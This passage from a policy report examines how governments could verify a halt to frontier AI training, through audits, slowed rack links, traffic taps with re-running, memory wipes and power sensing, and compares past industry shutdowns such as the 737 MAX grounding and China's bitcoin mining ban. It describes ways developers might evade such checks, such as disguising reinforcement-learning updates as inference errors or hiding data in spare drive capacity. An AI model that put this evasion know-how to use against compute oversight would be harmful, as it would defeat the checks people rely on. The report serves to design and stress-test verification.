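If inference continues while training is halted, people can do the first checks. The AI Futures Project's August proposals would give outside auditors much the same access as privileged employees, so they could check that the computing a company reports as serving customers is really used for that.

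The auditors would also have to look for training data. During a pause, a company could use its existing models to generate data for its next run, or pay another firm to generate it. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

The group expects auditors to be enough inside the United States if the government enforces the rules. They would be less reliable between rival states. Washington and Beijing would have to agree on the auditors, and a government that wanted to cheat could order a company to show them false records.

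Interviews make it riskier for a state to falsify records. Inspectors can question engineers separately about which jobs they stopped and compare the answers. Baker and colleagues note that interviews and whistleblower programs have precedents, but that their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about a secret run has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 200 people would have an 87 percent chance of exposure within the year, and one with 30 people would have a 26 percent chance. A state would choose its most loyal engineers and threaten them, so the real chances could be much lower.

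Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants without a rival state's permission. But a government may be unable to share evidence gathered this way, which would make it harder to persuade other countries that a violation has occurred.

Interviews could begin within days of an agreement. Auditors would probably need two to six weeks to get access and learn a company's systems, or less at a company that already has embedded evaluators.

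### Limiting traffic between racks

Inference-only verification uses equipment to check that chips are running only finished models. It relies on the fact, described earlier, that racks exchange far more data in ordinary training than in inference.

Clymer (2026), in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, considers unplugging the fast cables between racks and replacing them with much slower links. The table shows how long one rack would need to send an update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight:

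| Link | Speed | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Fast network between racks | 400 GB per second | 2.5 seconds |
| Ordinary copper link | 100 MB per second | 2.8 hours |
| Link limited to text | 100 KB per second | 116 days |

The slowest link is still fast enough for much of today's inference. In late 2025 Google had about 3 million H100-equivalents and processed 480 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a month. For a rack of 100 H100-equivalents, that averages about 6,000 tokens, or roughly 20 KB of data, a second. A service that produces video would need a much higher limit.

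Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar arrangement in which 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. They think this arrangement would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code, but inspectors would have to watch the hardware to make sure no one plugged the cables back in.

A developer could respond by using training methods that need less communication. Clymer estimates that compression could shrink updates by a factor of about 100 with little loss, so the terabyte would take a little over a day to send even on the slowest link. He also estimates that racks could train separate copies of a model for about four days before combining them. Developers have not shown that these methods work together at the frontier, but traffic limits alone may slow training much less than the table suggests.

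### Recording the traffic and re-running samples

The verifier, meaning the rival government or someone acting for it, therefore also needs to know what passes through the slow links. The owner will not want to hand over its model or its customers' messages. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, describes a way to check the traffic while keeping it inside the data center:

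1. A network tap on each monitored group of servers copies everything that goes in or out.
2. The tap turns each batch of data into a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing the data would change the hash, and no one can work out the data from the hash.
3. The hashes go to both the owner and the verifier. The owner keeps the original data, along with a list of what each batch contains.
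4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks the owner for the matching data.
5. The owner enters the data into isolated computers inside its own facility. These check that the data match the hashes.
6. The computers run the same requests through the model that the owner says it used, and check that they get the same answers.
7. The verifier learns only whether the sample passed.

Because the verifier already has the hashes, the owner can't rewrite its records after learning which ones the verifier has picked. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) applies the same idea to a whole data center by tapping every wire that carries information in or out.

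Re-running can detect training because training changes a model's weights. During a halt, the two governments could agree on a list of finished models that companies may run. If a company secretly ran a newer version on a rack, the answers from that rack would not match the approved model's.

The verifier needs to check only a small sample of answers. If it checks one in 10,000 and the owner has sent out 1,000 false records, the chance of catching at least one is about 10 percent. The chance rises to 63 percent with 10,000 false records and to over 99 percent with 50,000. Even if re-running an answer took ten times as much computing as producing it, the checks would add only 0.1 percent to the total computing used.

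Each side also has to be sure that the other's equipment has not been rigged. Cankaya's design does not need a chip that both sides trust, which nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build, with little success. Each government supplies its own computers for the re-runs, and no result leaves the room unless they agree. Fiber splitters let the owner see exactly what the verifier's equipment sends out. The splitters are fused strands of glass, which both sides can inspect under a microscope.

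Some mismatches will be innocent, because a chip can make an error or the same model can give a slightly different answer on different hardware. If the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, the agreement will collapse, but if it excuses them all, cheaters can pass off violations as errors. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

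The system also needs guards or cameras to watch who enters the building and what they touch, because an owner could otherwise run a cable around the tap.

### How reinforcement learning could continue

Reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to rule out than pretraining because so much of it is inference. Clymer describes how a developer might continue it despite both slow links and re-running. Suppose the developer has 5 percent of its chips in a secret data center:

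1. The secret chips adjust the weights and send a new version of the model to the monitored racks.
2. The monitored racks use it to attempt tasks while appearing to serve customers.
3. The racks send the best attempts back, disguised as the small errors that occur in ordinary inference.
4. The secret chips train on those attempts and send out another version.

In current prototypes, about 1 percent of answers can fail to match without raising suspicion. That might be enough for the developer to continue RL training, which can work well using only a small, carefully chosen share of the attempts. Uploading a new model would be slow, but a compact 3 GB model could be sent over a 100 KB-per-second link in about eight hours.

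Clymer thinks any one of three measures would probably stop this with today's algorithms. The verifier could account for more than 95 percent of the racks' computing or memory, erase the racks' memory every few minutes, or reduce the leak in the re-running system from 1 percent of traffic to less than 0.01 percent. He estimates that developers would then need at least a year to get around the restrictions, unless AI was rapidly speeding up their research. He was at first unsure whether any of these measures could be ready on short notice, but later added that re-running and memory checks probably could be.

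### Wiping a rack's memory

Erasing a rack's memory would delete any new weights trained on it or copied to it. The owner could then reload an approved model. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes tests of a way to prove that the memory is empty.

The verifier sends the rack a starting number, and the rack uses it to calculate enough data to fill all its memory. The verifier then asks for the data at random locations and allows perhaps a thousandth of a second for each reply. The rack can't recalculate the data that quickly, so it can pass only if the data are stored in its memory, which leaves no room for a hidden model. Every part of the rack has to be wiped at the same time, because otherwise the owner could move the model from one part to another ahead of the wipe.

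Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, and wiped more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory along with an attached drive. It then measured how quickly an Nvidia H200 server could calculate the data. From this it estimated that wiping the working memory of one tray of newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes.

Disks were much slower to wipe. Amodo filled a one-terabyte drive in about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage would take about 24 hours, though writing to several drives at once might be much faster. Flash drives also contain spare capacity that a computer can't normally reach, which could exceed 100 TB across a full rack. These figures are extrapolations, since Amodo did not wipe a full rack. An owner who rewrote the drives' internal software might hide data in the spare capacity even after a wipe.

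A simpler solution would be to keep disks out of the racks and let the racks load approved models from storage that the verifier has checked. If this worked, the time for a wipe would fall to around 43 minutes. Amodo plans to study designs with separate storage.

That is still too slow to wipe a rack every few minutes, as Clymer recommends. Wiping every eight hours would use 9 percent of the rack's time, and the remaining seven hours and 17 minutes would be just too short to upload a 3 GB model at 100 KB per second. But a developer that shrank its model to 2 GB could upload it and use it for almost two hours before the next wipe.

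### Accounting for the electricity

Baker and colleagues also describe sensors that would measure the chips' electricity use. The verifier could use these readings to estimate how much computing the chips had done and compare it with the work the owner had declared. A large gap would suggest hidden training.

The estimates need to be very accurate. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to test verification equipment against a team that tries to defeat it. One target is to estimate computing from power use to within 10 percent. At Colossus 2, a 10 percent error could hide almost 150,000 H100-equivalents, more than enough for a frontier run. That accuracy would also fall short of Clymer's 95 percent threshold.

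Power use alone can't show what kind of work the chips did. An owner can change the size of each calculation to make a training run's power draw follow almost any pattern, including one that resembles inference.

### How soon the equipment could be ready

Cankaya wants a system that engineers can install in weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the chips, and ideally less than 1 percent. No one has yet built the full system. According to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the firm was working in the summer of 2026 on a pilot with network taps and re-running on a single rack of H200s.

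Other estimates range from very soon to years away. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists how computing is split between training and inference among the things states could verify now or soon. This is probably true for a cooperative company but too optimistic for a rival state that wants to cheat. Clymer thinks cable removal and traffic limits could be secure with a year's lead time, and that re-running probably could be too.

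Making the taps may take longer than installing them. Cankaya, in *Research Note*, asks whether factories could make enough in time, and whether a split fiber would need an amplifier to carry a strong enough signal. The five largest data centers have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. That is about 27,000 racks if each holds 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or 180 H100-equivalents. Once they had the equipment, 100 crews each equipping 10 racks a day would finish in just under four weeks.

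### Features built into new chips

A chip could also record what it runs, or block anything its owner has not declared. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually show more about a chip's activities than any other method. Some of the necessary features are already common because they protect customers from hackers.

Protecting these features from the chip's owner or manufacturer is harder. An owner might extract the secret key that signs the chip's records and use it to forge them. A government might worry that the manufacturer had hidden a weakness in the chip. Cankaya cites researchers who altered a chip's behavior without adding any parts, by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. Even an electron microscope could hardly detect the change.

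A change to chip hardware takes more than two years to reach the market. If Nvidia started now, the first chips with the change would probably be its Feynman generation, due in 2028, and chips already in use would not have it. Changing the software that controls existing chips might take only a month or two but would give much weaker protection.

Scher and Thiergart prefer a secure processor next to each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

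These are rough estimates of how long each method would take to provide useful evidence if both governments cooperated but had not prepared.

| Method | What it can show | How a state might cheat | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified power-off | Known sites are not computing | Run chips on circuits meant for other services | 2–8 weeks |
| Auditors and interviews | Declared jobs have stopped | Show false records and use loyal staff | Days to 6 weeks |
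| Cutting fast links between racks | Ordinary large-scale training would be very slow | Train with less communication | 1–6 months |
| Taps, re-running and memory wipes | Racks are running only approved models | Hide data among ordinary errors | 1–2 years |
| Separate secure processors | Chips are doing the declared work | Defeat the case or the processor | 2–3 years |
| Features in new chips | Chips are doing the declared work | Steal keys or hide weaknesses in the chip | More than 2 years, and only for new chips |

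### Shutting chips down or letting inference continue

A government that has not prepared could not prove quickly that training has stopped without causing major disruption. The AI Futures Project warns that without preparation, each country might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a time, because nothing less would convince the other side. With preparation, countries could keep the chips on and verify that they were being used only for inference.

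The extra equipment could soon cost less than keeping chips switched off. At 10 percent of the price of a $30,000 H100, it would cost $3,000 per chip. A chip that brings in about $2.20 an hour would lose that much revenue if it were off for 57 days. If the equipment cost 1 percent of the chip's price, the lost revenue would match it in less than six days.

Leaders would hesitate longer over a total shutdown than over a halt to training alone. Equipment that allows inference to continue could therefore save more time by speeding up their decision than by speeding up verification.

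Two unprepared governments could also combine the methods by first turning off nearly all the chips, with inspectors confirming this, and then letting each site restart inference once it had taps and slow links. Companies would have a strong reason to install the equipment quickly, since they would earn nothing until they did.

### The plan in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's most detailed proposal for a verified agreement is the scenario in *AI 2040*, also called Plan A (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The group published it on July 9 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, about ten years later than the group would otherwise expect. Companies make all their AI research public, and the two countries monitor each other's chips.

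By the rough estimates above, network taps, re-running and memory wipes would take one to two years to provide useful evidence. The scenario allows enough time for this, since the two governments don't reach a deal until 2029. If they needed to halt training in 2027, they might have to do it before the equipment was ready.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan as "only half of a deal". It argues that the plan details how governments would make all computing visible but has no real procedures for making decisions under the agreement. During a halt, if re-running turned up a suspicious mismatch, the two countries would need to know who decides whether it was a violation and how soon the other side may resume training.

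Plan A would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 but let countries keep adding chips, and Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that this would make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. Total compute would grow about 100 times by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. If the agreement then collapsed, developers would have about 10,000 times as much compute to race ahead with. The AI Futures Project recognizes this danger and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction," under which a country that broke the deal could expect to lose its chips.

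A halt that still allows inference creates a smaller version of the same problem, because companies would keep buying chips to serve their customers. They would add relatively few in a few months, but if the recent trend continued, there would be about ten times as many chips after two years as at the start of the halt.

### Monitoring and the will to comply

A more basic objection is that monitoring can't make a government want to stop. A network tap can reveal that a country is training, but it can't force the country to stop or its rivals to respond. *AI 2040* largely sets this problem aside. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, said on a Lawfare podcast that the scenario assumes the government will do what the group recommends. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the related objection that China would reject any deal that kept it behind the United States,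 while the United States would insist on staying ahead.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether countries can verify it. A government may be willing to stop if its rival does, but refuse because it can't tell whether the rival has. In the earlier example of two developers, a 43 percent chance of early discovery, which good monitoring could provide, was enough to make cheating worse than complying.

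Monitoring can also show whether a government is willing to comply. If it promises to halt but refuses inspectors, its rival learns this within days and can decide whether to keep its own chips off. Baker and colleagues suggest countries could treat such a refusal as a violation in itself.

This reply is much weaker when a government wants to get ahead even if its rival has stopped. Better taps would only give the rival earlier warning. In a discussion of Mowshowitz's article, a commenter who appears to have co-written the plan put the chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50 percent. They gave a secret project only about a 10 percent chance of reaching AI better than top human experts by then without being detected.

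## How quickly other industries have been shut down

Many of the times given so far are rough guesses. Past government shutdowns of other industries provide some check on them. The fastest of these took a few hours and the slowest took 12 years.

Like stop time, the time for each case runs from the trigger (the event that prompted the shutdown) until 90 percent of the activity had stopped. Leakage is the activity that continued or moved elsewhere. Official records rarely show when activity had fallen by 90 percent, so several of the times are estimates.

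### US airspace on September 11, 2001

Hijackers crashed an airliner into the World Trade Center in New York at 8:46 a.m. on September 11, 2001. A second plane hit at 9:03. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which directs American air traffic, began by stopping takeoffs nationwide. Its administrator, Jane Garvey, gave the order verbally at 9:26 and signed a written version three minutes later, according to the aviation publication AIN (2007).

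At 9:42 a.m. on September 11, 2001, staff at the FAA's command center learned from the news that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, on his first day as national operations manager, told controllers to land all of the about 4,500 aircraft in the air at the nearest airport. *The 9/11 Commission Report* calls this "an unprecedented order." *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre 2021) reports that the airspace was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 p.m.

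On September 11, 2001, US airspace was clear of civilian aircraft two hours and 34 minutes after the order to land, and three and a half hours after the first crash. Ninety percent of the aircraft had probably landed within one to two hours of the order. The FAA began letting flights resume two days later, a few at a time.

Even with radar, the FAA struggled to count the aircraft it had stopped. AIN gives an early estimate of 4,300, a later one of 4,546, and the 4,873 that Garvey gave Congress, which excluded planes flying by sight. The highest figure is 13 percent above the lowest. The discrepancy didn't matter that day, because controllers could see when the sky was empty. An authority that wants to stop 90 percent of something, or to stop one use of a machine and allow another, needs a much more accurate count.

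The order was new, but controllers and pilots already knew how to carry it out, because they land planes every day and the FAA regularly stops takeoffs at particular airports in bad weather. A pilot who ignored the order would also have run out of fuel within hours, whereas a training run on grid power can continue for months.

### The Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is the only case here that was worldwide. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. China's regulator grounded the model the next day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on March 12. The US regulator, the FAA, said that evening that it had no basis for a grounding, but it issued one on the afternoon of March 13, a few hours after Canada did. The FAA cited new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage.

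Airlines had 387 MAX planes, and three American companies flew 72 of them. If every country except the United States had grounded the MAX, only 81 percent of the fleet would have stopped flying. Grounding 90 percent of the planes therefore required the United States to act, which it did about three and a half days after the crash. Airlines complied within hours and afterwards flew the planes only without passengers, to move or test them.

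Each regulator decided for itself to ground the plane, without a treaty or prior negotiation. Each new decision made it harder for the remaining regulators to justify waiting. Regulators could act alone because an airline gained little by flying a plane that its passengers were afraid to board. An AI developer that keeps training while others stop may gain a valuable lead, so its government has more reason to resist joining a halt.

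The MAX grounding looks much slower when measured from the first crash. A Lion Air plane went down off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and regulators let the model keep flying for another 135 days. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let airlines fly the plane while Boeing worked on new software, and changed that decision only after a second crash.

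The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding, but Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023. Boeing kept building the planes until January 2020 and had about 400 in storage by then. AI companies could similarly accumulate chips during a halt.

### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent for halting AI training, because officials had to stop energy-intensive computing in thousands of places. Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that repeatedly guess the answer to a numerical puzzle. The miner who finds an answer adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and receives new bitcoins. The network's total computing power, called its hash rate, is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), or quintillions of guesses a second.

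China's central government had discouraged cryptocurrency mining for years, with little local effect. Fortune's *What helped spur China’s crypto crackdown?* (2021) explains that officials in some remote areas welcomed the industry for its revenue. A flood that trapped 21 people in a Xinjiang coal mine in April 2021 triggered the national ban. A preliminary investigation found that the owners had reopened the mine without permission, to meet cryptocurrency miners' demand for electricity.

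About six weeks later, on May 21, a committee of China's State Council called for action against bitcoin mining and trading. The State Council's official summary of the meeting, *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), covers the subject in only part of a sentence, sets no deadline, and leaves the provinces to work out what to do.

Inner Mongolia had already banned mining in April. Xinjiang, Qinghai and Yunnan announced bans or partial bans before Sichuan, which relied on cheap hydropower, issued its order on June 18. CoinDesk's *Sichuan Becomes Latest Chinese Province to Order Bitcoin Miner Shutdown* includes a translation. The order had three main parts:

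1. Local governments and power companies had to shut 26 named sites by June 20, with daily reports on their electricity use.
2. Power companies had to check their other customers and immediately cut off any miners they found.
3. Local governments had to search for more sites, close them and report by June 25.

Sichuan could set a two-day deadline because it had already prepared a list of mining sites. Earlier in June, its energy bureau had asked state power companies how many mining sites they supplied, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply for 26 bitcoin mining*. The 26 sites belonged to miners who had registered with the government. The Block expected the order to be less effective against miners who bought electricity privately from small power plants.

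The drop in Bitcoin's hash rate was visible within a day. The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge on Sichuan shutdown* (2021) reported a daily network average of 111 EH/s, compared with a weekly average of 127 EH/s before the order.

### How much Chinese mining stopped

By June 22, the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce had published an article titled *90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity shut down*. The evidence for that figure is less clear. Ju, Kumar and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* that Bitcoin's worldwide computing power fell 51 percent from mid-May to early July. The share of Chinese mining this represents depends on how much of the world's mining had been in China.

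Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, puts China's share at 46 percent in April 2021, down from 75.5 percent in September 2019. With a 46 percent share, even a complete stop in China would not explain the whole fall. Ju and colleagues use an estimate of about 75 percent, which would mean that only about two-thirds of Chinese mining had stopped (51 ÷ 75 = 68 percent). Rauchs's figure is more recent, but it rests on four mining pools that covered about 37 percent of the network. (A pool is a group of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards.)

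Miners also hid their locations. The pools' data showed no mining in China in July and August, then 30.5 EH/s in September, or 22 percent of the world total. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) describes it as unlikely that miners could have built so much capacity in a month, and suggests that many had kept working behind foreign internet addresses until they felt confident enough to use Chinese ones. Misleading addresses also affect its figures for Germany and Ireland, which show a noticeable share of mining although hardly any seems to take place there.

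China therefore stopped most of its mining about six weeks after the May decision, or 12 weeks after the mine accident, but it may never have stopped 90 percent. The ban briefly stopped about 50 percent of mining worldwide, far short of 90 percent.

### Where the machines went

Bitcoin's rules make it profitable for miners elsewhere to replace the ones that stop. In 2021 the network paid out about 900 new bitcoins a day, however many machines were competing for them. If half the machines shut down, the network makes its puzzles easier after a few weeks, and each remaining machine then earns about twice as many bitcoins as before. Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues conclude in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) that a ban in one country mostly moves mining to other countries unless it also lowers the price of bitcoin.

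The machines were easy to move. Before the ban, many miners went from Xinjiang to Sichuan every rainy season for the cheap hydropower, and Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 to 61 percent during the 2020 season. In 2021 they went abroad instead. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of mining hardware crossing the border and Kazakh companies receiving many calls from Chinese owners.

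Between April and August, the American share of world mining rose from 16.8 to 35.4 percent and Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 percent, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021). These shares rose partly because mining fell elsewhere. Kazakhstan soon had power cuts and turned against the new miners, raising taxes on mining and pursuing those who were unregistered.

According to the Cambridge data, the worldwide hash rate fell to a low of 57 EH/s on June 27. By December 21, less than six months later, miners outside China and hidden miners inside it had brought it back to 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban.

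### Covert mining since the ban

Beijing issued its first detailed national notice on September 24, 2021, four months after the decision. The notice prohibited new mining projects and barred power companies from supplying existing ones. China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) explains that it also forbade companies to disguise mining as a data center business. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) adds that the government would judge local officials partly on whether they kept new mining out. That November, the Communist Party expelled a former senior official in Jiangxi province who had supported mining, according to the news site Forkast.

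Mining came back despite the ban, and by the end of October 2025 China had about 14 percent of the world total, according to Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. The price of bitcoin had risen, Xinjiang had more electricity than it could send elsewhere, and some local governments had built more data centers than they could fill. The mining machine maker Canaan earned 2.8 percent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024.

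*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) reports that a new crackdown in Xinjiang in December 2025 switched off about 400,000 machines. If each drew 2.5 kW, they used 1,000 MW in total, nearly as much as the computing equipment at Amazon's New Carlisle site. Power companies would almost certainly have noticed a load that large, even if it was spread over many sites. Officials probably knew about much of it and let it continue. After the crackdown, China still had about 86 percent of the previous quarter's computing power.

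A later edition of Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) put China's mining power at 115 EH/s by mid-2026, or 12.2 percent of the world total. In early 2021, before the ban, its 46 percent share was roughly 70 EH/s. China now has more mining power illegally than it had legally then, mainly because the machines have improved. Better chips could likewise make a small amount of evasion more dangerous with each year of a long AI halt.

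A government may also exempt itself from its own ban. Venezuela reaffirmed a complete ban on mining in May 2026, but mining there grew by about 20 percent between March and June. Philpot attributes the growth to the state, which runs most of the country's mining.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Frontier AI clusters are much harder to move than cryptocurrency mining machines. A mining machine works alone and needs only electricity and a slow internet connection. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips weighs about 1.4 metric tons and needs liquid cooling, and a large training run needs hundreds of racks with fast links between them. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would fill about 556 racks, which 40 trucks could carry, but the owner would need a building at the destination with 110 MW of power and suitable cooling. A new one takes a year or more to build.

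A training run can move abroad without its chips. A developer could copy a 14-terabyte checkpoint to another country in just over three hours at 10 gigabits per second. It would then need enough spare chips there to continue the run, and few places have 100,000 to rent.

Ju and colleagues compare the mining ban with a case that looks more like a cloud cutoff. In November 2022 the German hosting company Hetzner shut out computers checking transactions for Solana, another cryptocurrency, which disabled almost a fifth of the network's checking capacity. Solana's users could assign their coins to other operators within hours. The network took about 49 days to become as widely distributed as before, whereas Bitcoin took more than six months after the Chinese ban. An AI developer that rents its chips could move almost as easily if other clouds had room.

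China acted alone when it banned Bitcoin mining, so miners could move legally to Texas or Kazakhstan. The ban is therefore a better guide to a training halt by the United States or China alone than to a halt by both. If both halted, a developer would have far fewer places to go, though countries in the Gulf or Southeast Asia could host some training, as Kazakhstan hosted miners, on a smaller scale.

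The mining ban was also easier to check in one respect, because Bitcoin has a public measure of computing power that AI training lacks. Anyone can estimate Bitcoin's worldwide computing power from how quickly miners add to the ledger, so outsiders could watch the total fall day by day.

Some of the differences would make an AI halt easier. Five American companies and a few Chinese ones do most frontier training, while China had to deal with many small miners. A bitcoin machine can only mine bitcoin, so its owner had to move it, hide it or lose the investment. An AI company could still earn money from its training chips by running finished models, so it would have less reason to defy the order.

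### American car production in early 1942

The United States stopped making civilian cars about two months after Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, brought it into the Second World War. The government banned most sales of new cars at the start of January and then ordered manufacturers to end production by early February. Ford built its last civilian car on February 10, 65 days after the attack.

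Carmakers had resisted earlier cuts because 1941 was a very good year for sales, but the government began reducing their quotas that summer. Officials and companies therefore already had a system for limiting production when the United States entered the war. Companies built nearly 223,000 cars in 1942 before stopping, many from parts they already had. Nuclear powers similarly used the weeks before their 1958 testing moratorium to carry out more tests.

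Very few cars were made during the shutdown, only about 750 in 1943 and 1944 combined, compared with almost 3.8 million in 1941. A few large firms had made most of the country's cars, and a secret assembly line would have been hard to supply with steel and rubber, which the government also controlled. Ford resumed civilian production in July 1945.

The companies had little reason to cheat because the government paid them well to use their factories to make tanks, trucks and aircraft engines. Income from inference could similarly leave AI companies with little reason to cheat on a training halt.

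### Reactors after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Germany reacted faster than Japan. On March 15, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced that Germany's seven oldest reactors would shut for three months. The ones that were still running were off within days, and an eighth reactor that was already idle stayed off.

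Germany had 17 reactors and could replace the electricity from eight of them fairly easily. The last three of the other nine ran until April 15, 2023, so Germany did not pass 90 percent of reactors closed until 12 years after the trigger. Officials took only a few months to decide to close these nine, but they set the schedule to give the country time to find other sources of power.

The first closures also had a legal flaw. In 2013 a court ruled that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully when it ordered the utility RWE to shut its Biblis plant, partly because officials had not given the company a proper hearing. The reactors stayed closed because parliament had since passed a law ending their operation.

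Japan's 54 reactors shut down in stages after the March 2011 earthquake, without one national order covering them all. Some stopped automatically when the earthquake struck, and two more closed in May at the prime minister's request. The rest ran until their next routine inspections, which were at most 13 months apart, and stayed off because local leaders would not agree to a restart. About 90 percent were off after ten months, and the last shut down on May 5, 2012. Two ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, but lasting restarts began only in August 2015.

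A government could stop AI training in the same way, by letting current runs finish and banning new ones. Companies would probably resist this less than an immediate stop, but it could take several months.

### Deepwater drilling in 2010

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers and starting a huge oil spill. President Obama announced a six-month halt to deepwater drilling 37 days later, and the Interior Department issued the order the next day. The order suspended work on 33 wells but let wells already producing oil continue, much as a halt on AI training would let companies keep running finished models.

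Crews had to seal each well safely before leaving it. That probably took most of them between a few days and three weeks. A few rigs later left for other countries, including Egypt.

Companies that served the rigs sued, and on June 22, 25 days after the order, a federal judge in New Orleans suspended the moratorium. He found that the department had not shown why one rig's failure justified stopping every deepwater rig. An appeals court refused to restore the order, but on July 12 the department issued a new one with a fuller explanation. Drilling barely resumed in the meantime, because companies expected the second order and did not want to restart for only a few weeks. The government lifted the moratorium in October but did not approve the first new well of the affected kind until February 2011.

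An AI company could restart a training run from its checkpoint much faster than a crew can reopen a well. A 20-day injunction that made little difference to drilling could therefore give a developer 20 days of training.

### What made some shutdowns faster

The two aviation cases were fast mainly because regulators already had the power to stop flights and staff ready to use it. Sliney needed no new law, and the FAA could ground the MAX on the day it changed its mind. Drilling also had an existing regulator, but officials took more than five weeks to decide on the moratorium and then lost in court.

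Visible deaths sped up decisions, but not always. People around the world saw the September 11 attacks on television. The first MAX crash was just as visible as the second, but regulators could treat it as an isolated accident. The connection between bitcoin and a flooded coal mine was much less obvious, and the Chinese government took six weeks to act.

Shutdowns were easier to carry out when an industry had few operators. A few airlines and car companies could stop almost all activity in their industries, and they had too much to lose by openly defying orders. Chinese miners were numerous and mobile, and many had friends in local government. Germany's reactors had only four main owners, but most kept running for years because people needed the electricity.

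Frontier AI training has few operators, and their engineers routinely stop and restart runs. But no regulator has clear authority to stop training, and an AI accident might be hard for outsiders to see or understand. The shutdowns in other industries therefore support the short estimates of how quickly companies could end their runs much more than they support a short estimate of how quickly the decision to halt could be made.

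### The shutdowns that never happened

These cases make shutdowns look faster and more successful than they usually are, because historians have little to record when an industry carries on. Suppose ten accidents raise alarm about ten different industries. Two of the industries shut down within a week, one shuts down after a year, and seven never stop. A list of the shutdowns would show a median time of a week or less, even though most of the accidents didn't lead to a shutdown at all.

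Failed attempts are easy to overlook for the same reason. Doctors had linked asbestos to deadly lung disease by the 1930s, but the US Environmental Protection Agency did not order a broad ban until 1989. A court overturned most of it two years later, and the agency banned the last type still in use only in 2024. Other failures include China's early efforts to stop cryptocurrency mining, the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause, and the months between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, when regulators left the plane in service.

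Records of leakage are similarly biased because they omit the most successful evaders. In the table, the times to the decision, the order and the 90 percent point are all measured from the trigger.

| Case and trigger | Decision | Order | 90 percent stopped | Leakage | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace: first crash, September 11, 2001 | 56 minutes | 56 minutes | About 2–3 hours | Almost none | After 2 days |
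| Boeing 737 MAX: second crash, March 10, 2019 | 1 day in China, 3.5 days in the US | Same day as each decision | About 3.5–4 days | Flights without passengers | After 20 months in the US, 46 in China |
| Chinese cryptocurrency mining: coal mine flood, April 2021 | About 6 weeks | Up to 10 weeks, by province | About 12 weeks, if ever | Miners moved abroad or hid, and China had 12 percent of world mining in mid-2026 | Still banned, but the world total recovered within 6 months |
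| US civilian cars: Pearl Harbor, December 7, 1941 | 4–7 weeks | 4–7 weeks | About 8–9 weeks | About 750 cars in two years | After 41 months |
| German reactors: Fukushima, March 11, 2011 | 4 days for the first eight | Within a week for the first eight | 12 years | None | Never |
| Japanese reactors: Fukushima, March 11, 2011 | No single decision | No national order | About 10 months | Two reactors ran in 2012–2013 | Lasting restart from August 2015 |
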